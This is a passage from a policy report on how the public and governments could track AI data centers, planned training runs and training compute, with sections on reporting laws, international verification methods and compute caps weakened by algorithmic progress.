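Experts also disagree about what counts as one site. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis counts campuses as one site if fast networks let a company train one model across all of them, and its top two were groups of Google sites around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI normally combines only buildings less than about 10 km apart. Anyone who wanted to limit the size of a data center would first have to define what counts as one.

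### Climate trackers now count the power plants

Global Energy Monitor, which helped build the fossil fuel registry, has 25 datasets, but none tracks data centers. However, many data centers now have their own gas-fired power plants because a grid connection can take years. These plants appear in Global Energy Monitor's tracker of oil and gas power stations.

*U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) counts 189 GW of gas power in development to supply US data centers directly. That is about nine times the combined power capacity of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Only 16.9 GW was under construction. More than half of the projects had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and almost a quarter had no start year. Martos calls it "nearly impossible" to tell which projects will be built.

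Other counts differ, but they also show far more on-site gas power planned than built. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported 114 GW planned worldwide, with 2 GW operating and about 7.5 GW under construction. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) presents a tracker that Cleanview updates daily. It covers more than 100 plants and lists each generator's make and model.

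Thomas estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically gone into operation (Human Progress, *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*). If that rate held for the 189 GW, about 57 GW would be built. The rate may not hold in this boom, because builders have more money than usual but have to wait years for turbines.

Some climate groups track the companies instead of the plants. In July, Climate Power (2026) launched a tracker of how eight large technology companies power their data centers and how much air pollution this causes. Like Global Energy Monitor, Climate Power set out to measure pollution, not computing capacity. The data are still useful for measuring both, because a power plant next to a data center is hard to hide and needs its own permit.

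### Requests for grid power

Developers that want electricity from the grid have to request it from a utility, but the queue of requests greatly overstates the number of planned data centers. A developer that has not chosen a location can ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets a connection first. Each request then counts as a separate project. Other developers ask for power before they have a customer or financing, hoping to sell their place in the queue. People in the industry call these projects phantom data centers.

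Public totals rarely show which requests for power are duplicates. Utilities often keep the applicant's name confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a 500 MW request in Ohio and a 500 MW request in Indiana are for the same project. A utility that requires a large deposit will have a more reliable queue of requests than one that doesn't.

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a planned 600 MW expansion in Abilene, but the developer still plans to build it for a different customer. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft has since taken over 900 MW next door, which is probably the same expansion with cooling included. *Stargate Scales Back*, Kearl's article for the energy data company Enverus, presents the dropped expansion as an example of inflated queues. It is a poor example of that, but it shows that a plan can survive a change of customer.

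### Official statistics and company accounts

The European Union has the most systematic official reporting. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. EU rules treat the figures for individual sites as confidential, so the public sees only totals, such as how much power a country's data centers used. The requirement covers only existing data centers, so the public can't use these reports to learn what companies plan to build.

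In the United States, the main national figures are estimates. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a report for the Department of Energy that put data centers at 4.4% of electricity use in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028. States and counties hold most of the useful records on individual sites, since they issue air permits, approve land use and register owners. UnGovr's sources include such records from California, Virginia and Ireland. How much the public can find therefore depends on whether the local authority puts its files online.

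Accounts and statements to investors are better evidence about money, because companies that mislead investors face penalties under securities law. Oracle told investors on a call that six buildings had been delivered, which settled a question that images of Abilene could not. But companies disclose what matters to investors, which seldom includes where a building is.

Anthropic, for example, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a filing of 2 November 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for around 24 GW of IT power, more than all 99 sites in the hub have today. The true figure is probably lower because much of the money will go to renting chips rather than building sites. The spending total also doesn't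 show which sites Anthropic will use. Some are probably already in Epoch AI's database, so adding Anthropic's capacity to the database's total would count them twice.

### Which evidence shows a firm decision?

Many announced data centers will never open, so a campaign that counted them all would soon lose credibility. For fossil fuels, counting only developed reserves avoids this problem, because they require a final investment decision. The table similarly ranks the evidence that a data center will open, from weakest to strongest.

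| Evidence | What the builder has committed | What outsiders can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or preliminary agreement | Often nothing binding | Someone would like to build |
| Request for grid power | A fee or deposit | Someone is interested in this location, perhaps as one of several |
| Air quality or building permit | A site and a design | There is a serious plan of a stated size |
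| Order for turbines or engines | A contract with a supplier | The builder expects to need the power, though it could resell the equipment |
| Foundations and walls | Part of the construction budget | Someone will probably finish a data center here |
| Cooling equipment in place | Most of the construction budget | The building will have roughly this much power |
| Chips delivered | Nearly the whole cost | The capacity exists and is no longer a plan |

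Announcements in the Gulf are examples of the weakest kind. An older Epoch AI database lists a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, in Saudi Arabia, based on a $5 billion agreement signed in 2025, and marks it as uncertain. At Epoch AI's typical cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the whole campus would cost about $45 billion, nine times the value of the agreement. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals of more than 100 MW each in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as all the sites Epoch AI covers.

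The International Energy Agency's data on final investment decisions come closest to the test used for developed reserves. According to Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*, the investment approved since the start of 2025 in new gas turbines for US data centers with their own power plants exceeds the total for any country except the United States. These decisions cover only power plants, though, and a data center that uses the grid doesn't need its own.

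The best public equivalent for data centers is Epoch AI's rule that construction must have started, which is a weaker test than the one for oil fields. An oil company spends most of its money before it produces any oil, and it can't move the well. A data center's owner spends about two thirds of the money on servers and networking, which go in last and could go somewhere else. Construction can also stop partway, as it did in January 2025 on the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin.

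Stargate shows that a plan can be well known while most of it is unfinished. In April 2026, its seven US sites had more than 9 GW of planned capacity, of which 0.3 GW, at one site, was operating. Workers were laying foundations or putting up buildings at five of the other six, so Epoch AI called the programme "more than pure ambition". At the sixth, in Lordstown, Ohio, they had only cleared some land.

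Firm evidence also comes late. Among the sites in the original hub, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Anyone who counts a site only once its foundations are visible has perhaps two years' notice. Permits give a little more notice, but the permit for the 360 MW power plant at Abilene did not, because Texas approved it six days after Crusoe applied.

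### Secrecy, China and unknown users

Developers have commercial reasons to hide their plans, since landowners raise their prices when they learn that a technology company is buying. Many buy land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, as Meta did for Hyperion with Laidley LLC. They also ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may not hear of a project until it comes up for a vote. These practices delay disclosure more than they prevent it, because a large site eventually needs permits and a substation, but the delay covers the months when a plan is easiest to change.

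In China, outsiders have far fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes how analysts use indirect evidence to study a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. They judge whether a building is running from water vapour above the cooling towers and from coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. When a local government announced that one building had passed its completion check, they added three months for installing servers. They estimate the number of chips partly from the share of racks reportedly in use in the surrounding area, about 76%.

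The resulting figures look more precise than they are. Epoch AI puts the site at 170 MW now and 351 MW in early 2028. One report suggests the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but the analysts have not been able to confirm this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without better information, for example from a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

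Projects in the Gulf states are a little easier to track, because companies there often announce them. Epoch AI (2025) located and analysed the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates soon after launching the hub. But permits there are not public, so the analysts can see only what is already being built, and announcements such as Khazna's are unreliable evidence about projects where construction has not started.

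Even at well-documented American sites, the public may not know which company uses the data center. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, and the contracts often don't name the site. The turbines, coolers and substations outside look the same whichever company's models run on the chips. For some data centers, Epoch AI marks the owner or user as "speculative". The user can even be a competitor of the owner. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, another AI developer. Also, not every building on a campus serves AI. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's sites around Columbus had more than 1 GW of capacity, about half of it for AI.

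## Can planned AI training runs be tracked?

Even when the public knows which company uses a data center, it doesn't know what the company does there. Companies decide on training runs in private, and no government publishes a list of planned ones. Outsiders have often misjudged the size of even finished runs.

### From a data center to a training run

Suppose a site has 1 GW of power for its computing equipment. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking around it, so the site could hold about 714,000 of them. Each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and a company training a model might reach 40% of that speed. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time the site would perform:

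714,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The company could use all of this compute for one very large training run, split it into 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP each, or do no training and use the site to answer users' queries for the 100 days, and outsiders could not tell which.

The same assumptions show how little of a large site a big run needs.

| Size of run | Time on the whole 1 GW site | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power for those chips |
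|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 hours | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 days | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 41 days | 289,000 | 405 MW |

California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company could use that much compute in 100 days with 41 MW of power. Epoch AI's database, the best public tracker, leaves out many data centers below 100 MW, so some training runs covered by the law could take place at sites that aren't in it.

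The total for the site is uncertain because it depends on the chips and the number format. Stargate's data center at Abilene has newer chips than the calculation assumes, and a gigawatt of those would do about 1.7 times as much work. The calculation also assumes 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with less precise 8-bit numbers, about twice its 16-bit speed. With newer chips and 8-bit numbers, the same gigawatt could do more than three times as much work.

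Most of the world's AI chips are probably not training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including Anthropic and the labs inside Google and Meta, together use less than half of the world's AI compute, though it expects their share to grow. These developers use much of that compute to serve customers and run experiments. Assuming that all new computing capacity will train frontier models would therefore greatly overstate how much training companies plan to do.

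### How far outsiders miss

Outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute after its release. If the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of data, the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. If the developer discloses its hardware instead, analysts multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Leading companies now rarely disclose either, so analysts work from indirect evidence such as prices.

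Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, did this for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He inferred from their price and a plausible profit margin that they had about 650 billion active parameters (those used for each token). He assumed 120 tokens of training data per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. The formula then gives his published guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

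On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates have typically been too high. Another Anthropic founder clarified, when asked, that this limit covers all stages of training.

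Nesov revised his guess the next day in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the news. He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter. The formula then gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier figure. To fit the same prices, he assumed that Anthropic uses about 40% of its chips' capacity when serving customers, instead of 60–70%. Both sets of numbers fit the public evidence, so he could not have determined from prices alone which was right.

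A factor of four is a large error for a model that people could already use. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are usually much more accurate, even though its analysts see the buildings only from outside.

Earlier estimates of the compute used to train Claude models were also too high. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded a correction by a writer who had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic had told the writer that it was not, and that it had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

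Four days before Kaplan's disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is about ten times the limit Kaplan gave for most Claude models. Sacks may still be right about some models, because Kaplan's statement doesn't cover other companies or every Claude model. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

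The meaning of "training run" is also becoming less clear. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data, to improve models by trial and error, and to train large models whose answers then teach smaller ones (distillation). Regulators often don't count this compute.

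Nesov suspects that one recent Opus model learned partly from a larger Anthropic model, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If he is right, models can share a training run or draw on more than one, so a tracker that listed one run per model would count some compute twice and miss some.

### Models and runs the public doesn't see

Outsiders can't estimate the compute of a model they have never heard of. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, the September model scores 181.8 and the November model 186.3, both above the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude available to customers. The public didn't see the September model's score until December.

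OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. Both companies published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. The loss is useful for judging capability, but an outsider can't convert it into FLOP without knowing how efficient the company's training methods are.

The public sometimes learns of a training run before it starts. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov expects this run to begin in January 2027 and guesses that it will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He previously expected 6 × 10^27, though he was counting 8-bit operations.

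Anthropic's announcement gave about as much notice as some exploration licences give climate campaigners. But it was voluntary, and Anthropic made it to show restraint. A company that planned to speed up would have less reason to announce a run, and its competitors would be the first to benefit from the announcement.

### Which laws require notice of a run?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose using compute thresholds to find models that need closer attention. They suggest that a developer that crosses a threshold should have to notify the regulator, which could then ask for tests and risk assessments. The EU requires this kind of notification. The United States required it for about 15 months, and the newer state laws do not require it.

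| Law | Threshold | Must the developer report a planned run? | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, to the European Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | A list of models, but not the notices | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Yes, to the Department of Commerce | Nothing | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
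| California SB 53 | 10^26 | No | Safety frameworks and reports on released models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | Safety frameworks | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | No | Safety frameworks | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to test the model and protect it from theft. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. The Act's preamble says this should happen early because developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so they know before training ends how much they will use.

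This makes the EU's rule the closest existing equivalent to a declaration of planned production. But Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only a list of models with systemic risk, and lets it protect trade secrets in doing so. The developer must also record the training compute in technical documents, which the Commission can request but the public can't. The duty to report covers only models meant for the EU market, so an American company may not have to report a model it trains purely for its own use.

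A company that devoted a 1 GW site to one model would pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours, well within the two weeks it has to report the run. Companies usually plan runs much further ahead, but one that decided on a run at short notice could legally report it after training had finished.

The Commission will probably receive many notices. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Forecasts like this depend on estimates of each model's compute, so they may be too high if outsiders have overestimated the compute used for other models, as they did for Claude.

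#### The American rule that covered sites and runs

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report plans to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners of computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second to report the clusters' locations and computing power. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, less than the capacity of one building at Abilene. The government would therefore have known about both the sites and the planned runs, which no public tracker can match.

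In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring companies to report their plans for the next six months every quarter. It never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI now describes it as defunct. Even if the rule had taken effect, campaigners would have gained little directly, because the department planned to keep the reports confidential.

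#### The state laws

California's SB 53 covers companies once they begin training a model that they intend to take past 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't require them to tell anyone that training has begun. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, large developers' main duties are to publish a safety framework, publish reports on their models, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers publish each model's report when they release the model, and the law doesn't require the report to state how much compute they used.

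Large developers must also summarize the risks of using their models internally and send these summaries to the office. Officials could learn about unreleased models from them, but the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

According to the California State Assembly, legislators excluded models below the compute threshold before passing the bill, and removed from it the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. California would therefore need another law, not just a regulation, to lower the threshold in response to Kaplan's disclosure.

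The state also relies on companies to work out whether the law covers them. The National Law Review advises developers to do this through a "threshold analysis". If a company said that training one of its models took just under 10^26 operations, outsiders could not show that it was wrong, because their estimates can be off by a factor of four.

SB 53 does not require companies to give notice of planned training runs, which fits the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check what they claim. The legislators wanted evidence about risks, and a list of planned runs would provide little of it.

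New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws rely on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), but they register as companies and don't list their training runs. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditors might well see plans for future runs, but their task is to check whether the developer follows its safety framework.

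None of the three laws collects information from the companies that rent out the chips, which also know about training runs. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that failed, would have put duties on these compute providers as well as on developers. The state could then have compared the providers' reports with the developers', much as Byrnes wanted two governments to report the same oil field.

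California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) sets out proposals for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The testers would know about runs while they were under way. But these are recommendations, and the announcement doesn't mention a public list of runs.

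### What an official registry could add

The fossil fuel registry that Byrnes proposed needed little more than honest declarations, because declaring a coal mine leaves little doubt about what is in it. With AI, a government could declare every chip in the country and still hide what the chips were used for. Two studies examine how other governments could check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine an agreement between countries such as the United States and China. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw on the literature and on interviews with 18 experts.

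Both studies separate declared compute from undeclared compute. Verifiers would have to check that companies use their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

#### Counting the declared chips

Scher and Thiergart say governments could start counting chips immediately. Each country would declare its data centers, and foreign inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

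Chips could eventually report their own location instead. A chip would reply to messages from servers around the world, and the time its replies took would show roughly where it was. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think manufacturers must first make chips harder to tamper with.

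#### Checking that known chips aren't training a large model

The operator of a data center would keep a log of what its chips did. Inspectors would rerun some of the logged work in a separate facility that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. They would then subtract the verified hours from the total to see whether enough remained for a forbidden run.

Verifying how chips were used is demanding at a large site. Over 100 days, the 714,000 chips in the 1 GW example would provide 1.7 billion chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 69 million chip-hours, or 4% of that total, so inspectors would have to verify more than 96% of the site's chip-hours to rule one out.

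In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that thorough auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with one gigawatt of computing capacity could still hide about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP every 100 days. But a 6% error would matter much less for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to check how much compute companies use to improve their models' capabilities.

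Inspectors might avoid some of this accounting by making large runs impractical. Chips must exchange a lot of data during training, but a chip that answers users sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. These groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any of the company's code.

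Another option is to attach a secure device to each chip that would record samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it could connect to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and researchers are still proposing prototypes.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal. It describes a device that sits between a data center and the outside world and records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything that passes through. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick some at random and ask the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random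 would have a 96% chance of exposing this.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get a finished model out of the data center unnoticed, but it would not stop a company from secretly training one inside. Other people would have to guard the building and make sure that no cable bypasses the device. The operator would also have to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement required.

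#### Finding undeclared compute

Scher and Thiergart would search for secret data centers mainly by tracking chips. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory and notice if some went missing. Finding the buildings could be harder, especially if a government wanted to hide them. Developers can also spread a run across many ordinary-looking sites.

Scher and Thiergart mention clusters of 5,000 chips as an example. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their full speed, six such clusters could together complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 100 days, ignoring the time lost in sending data between clusters. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor data centers that each use only about 7 MW.

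After Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a secret project could catch up with less compute. Nesov is less worried because he thinks the most dangerous abilities may still require larger runs, which would be easier to detect.

Baker and colleagues also propose rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and using governments' existing intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes could start quickly because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that threatened its engineers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and other public information, the main sources for today's public trackers, only as a supplement because they are less reliable.

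#### How soon could it work?

The table summarises the estimates in the two studies.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Could start immediately | Governments must grant access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors must have physical access |
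| Secure devices on existing chips | Under two years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart | Engineers have yet to prove the devices against a determined state |
| Re-running samples of the work | Needs trusted facilities that don't exist yet | Operators could disguise forbidden work |
| Security features built into chips | Needs further research | Owners may have to replace the chips they have |

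Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about international agreements in general, even ones that governments need very soon, because inspections can often replace missing technology. But they call detecting forbidden training runs difficult, and they expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the checks on and around chips until researchers have made much more progress.

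Both studies also assume that governments want such an agreement. Fossil fuel producers never agreed to fill in a registry, which would have been a much smaller burden than letting foreign inspectors into data centers.

#### What would stay confidential

Almost all of the methods would show what chips had done or were doing, and none would reveal a company's plans. A registry of planned runs would need a rule, like the one proposed in the United States in 2024, requiring developers to declare runs in advance. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with what later happened.

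The public would see little of this information. Baker and colleagues want to protect models, data and code from everyone outside the company, including the inspectors where possible. Software in a secure facility would examine the details, and the inspectors would learn only whether the company had followed the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without such limits could help thieves and concentrate power among those who held the information. Some location checks would show only a chip's general area.

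Companies already insist on secrecy when they voluntarily give outsiders access. METR, an independent evaluation group, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The size and timing of the next training run would be similarly useful to competitors.

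Companies may be more willing to publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Dean and Larsen want every leading company to publish such a breakdown. In their hypothetical example, a company spends 66% of its compute on making its models more capable, and cuts this to 20% when it agrees to slow down. Those percentages would show that the company had changed its priorities, but not how many models it planned to train, or when.

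## What limit could planned AI compute be measured against?

Even a complete and honest list of planned training runs would not show which were too large. The Production Gap Report can call a coal plan excessive because governments agreed on a temperature limit and scientists can convert it into tonnes of coal. Governments have not agreed on a comparable danger level for AI, and nobody has a formula that converts FLOP into danger. Several groups have proposed limits anyway, some in FLOP, some in percentages of a company's compute and some in days.

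### Why FLOP are not like tonnes

People who worry about AI disagree about how much of it is too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both want to slow down but would accept very different limits. In an essay on AI legislation, Amodei writes that he thinks companies can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland replied the next day that he thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

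Even if they agreed on a danger level, they could not reliably convert it into an amount of compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Compute was a better guide to a model's abilities when developers improved their models mainly by making pretraining larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could then track chips and electricity, and roughly predict what a model could do from the size of its training run.

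It is also unclear how a model's abilities translate into danger. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations does not prove that the limit addresses the risk. They leave that analysis to others.

Tonnes of CO2 also add up wherever people emit them, so governments can divide a carbon budget among countries and analysts can compare the budget with a world total. Training runs don't add up in the same way, because a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26 but produce a hundred weaker models. A world total would be little help in checking a limit on single runs, so a tracker would have to count the runs above the limit.

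### A cap on a single run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has published a full draft treaty. Its researchers want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. They think that could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

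- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The cap is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

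Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because one that was too high could be disastrous. They did not derive it from a danger level, since they say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Their approach is sensible if the alternative may be extinction, but it will persuade few people who don't already share their view of the risk, because DeepSeek-R1 has been available for almost two years without a catastrophe.

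The chip limit supports the cap because nobody could quickly break it with a cluster that is legal to own. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the rule on approval would be much easier to evade.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Those five years don't account for better algorithms, which will let 10^24 FLOP produce more capability in the future than it does today. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

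Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ 6^t

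A training run that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP one year later and 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP two years later. The original run would occupy about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, while 80 would be enough two years later.

At this rate, MIRI's cap would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent. After about 2.6 years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. And two years into the treaty, the 16 chips that anyone may own would need 50 days, down from five years, to match what 10^24 FLOP achieved at the start.

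A regulator could lower the cap every year to compensate. But to hold capability for two years at the level 10^24 FLOP can reach today, it would have to cut the cap to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A single server with eight H100s can perform that much computation in 100 days, so inspectors would have to look for individual servers.

MIRI's researchers expect this problem, so their treaty would also restrict research that makes frontier AI more capable. Governments would enforce the restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A fossil fuel treaty would not need such a restriction. The research restriction makes MIRI's proposal much harder to win support for, because it would forbid some scientists from pursuing and publishing ideas.

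### How fast is the erosion?

Most earlier estimates are lower than sixfold a year. *GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling AI's economic effects, cites a study that found the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. It puts the halving time across AI as a whole at roughly a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

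Ho and colleagues are unsure how large the gain is. In an appendix, they also estimate it directly and get between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they call these estimates unreliable.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examine an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period. Together, the inventions they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that the others added less than another tenfold. For small training runs, the total gain is therefore less than 100-fold over 11 years, or less than about 1.5-fold a year.

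They attribute most of the difference to scale. The largest gain came when developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest standard, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. So part of what looked like steady invention came from developers spending more on compute and getting more out of an idea they already had.

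If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap would weaken more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests, because developers could not use the improvements that help only in larger runs. But their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the period they studied ended in 2023. A run of 10^24 FLOP is also far larger than any of theirs, so 1.5-fold is probably too low for MIRI's cap.

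| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | FLOP needed after two years for what took 10^25 | Years until 10^24 FLOP achieves what 10^26 does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit for small runs | 4.3 × 10^24 | 11 |
| 2-fold | *GATE*, AI as a whole | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 2.8-fold | *GATE*, language models | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 |
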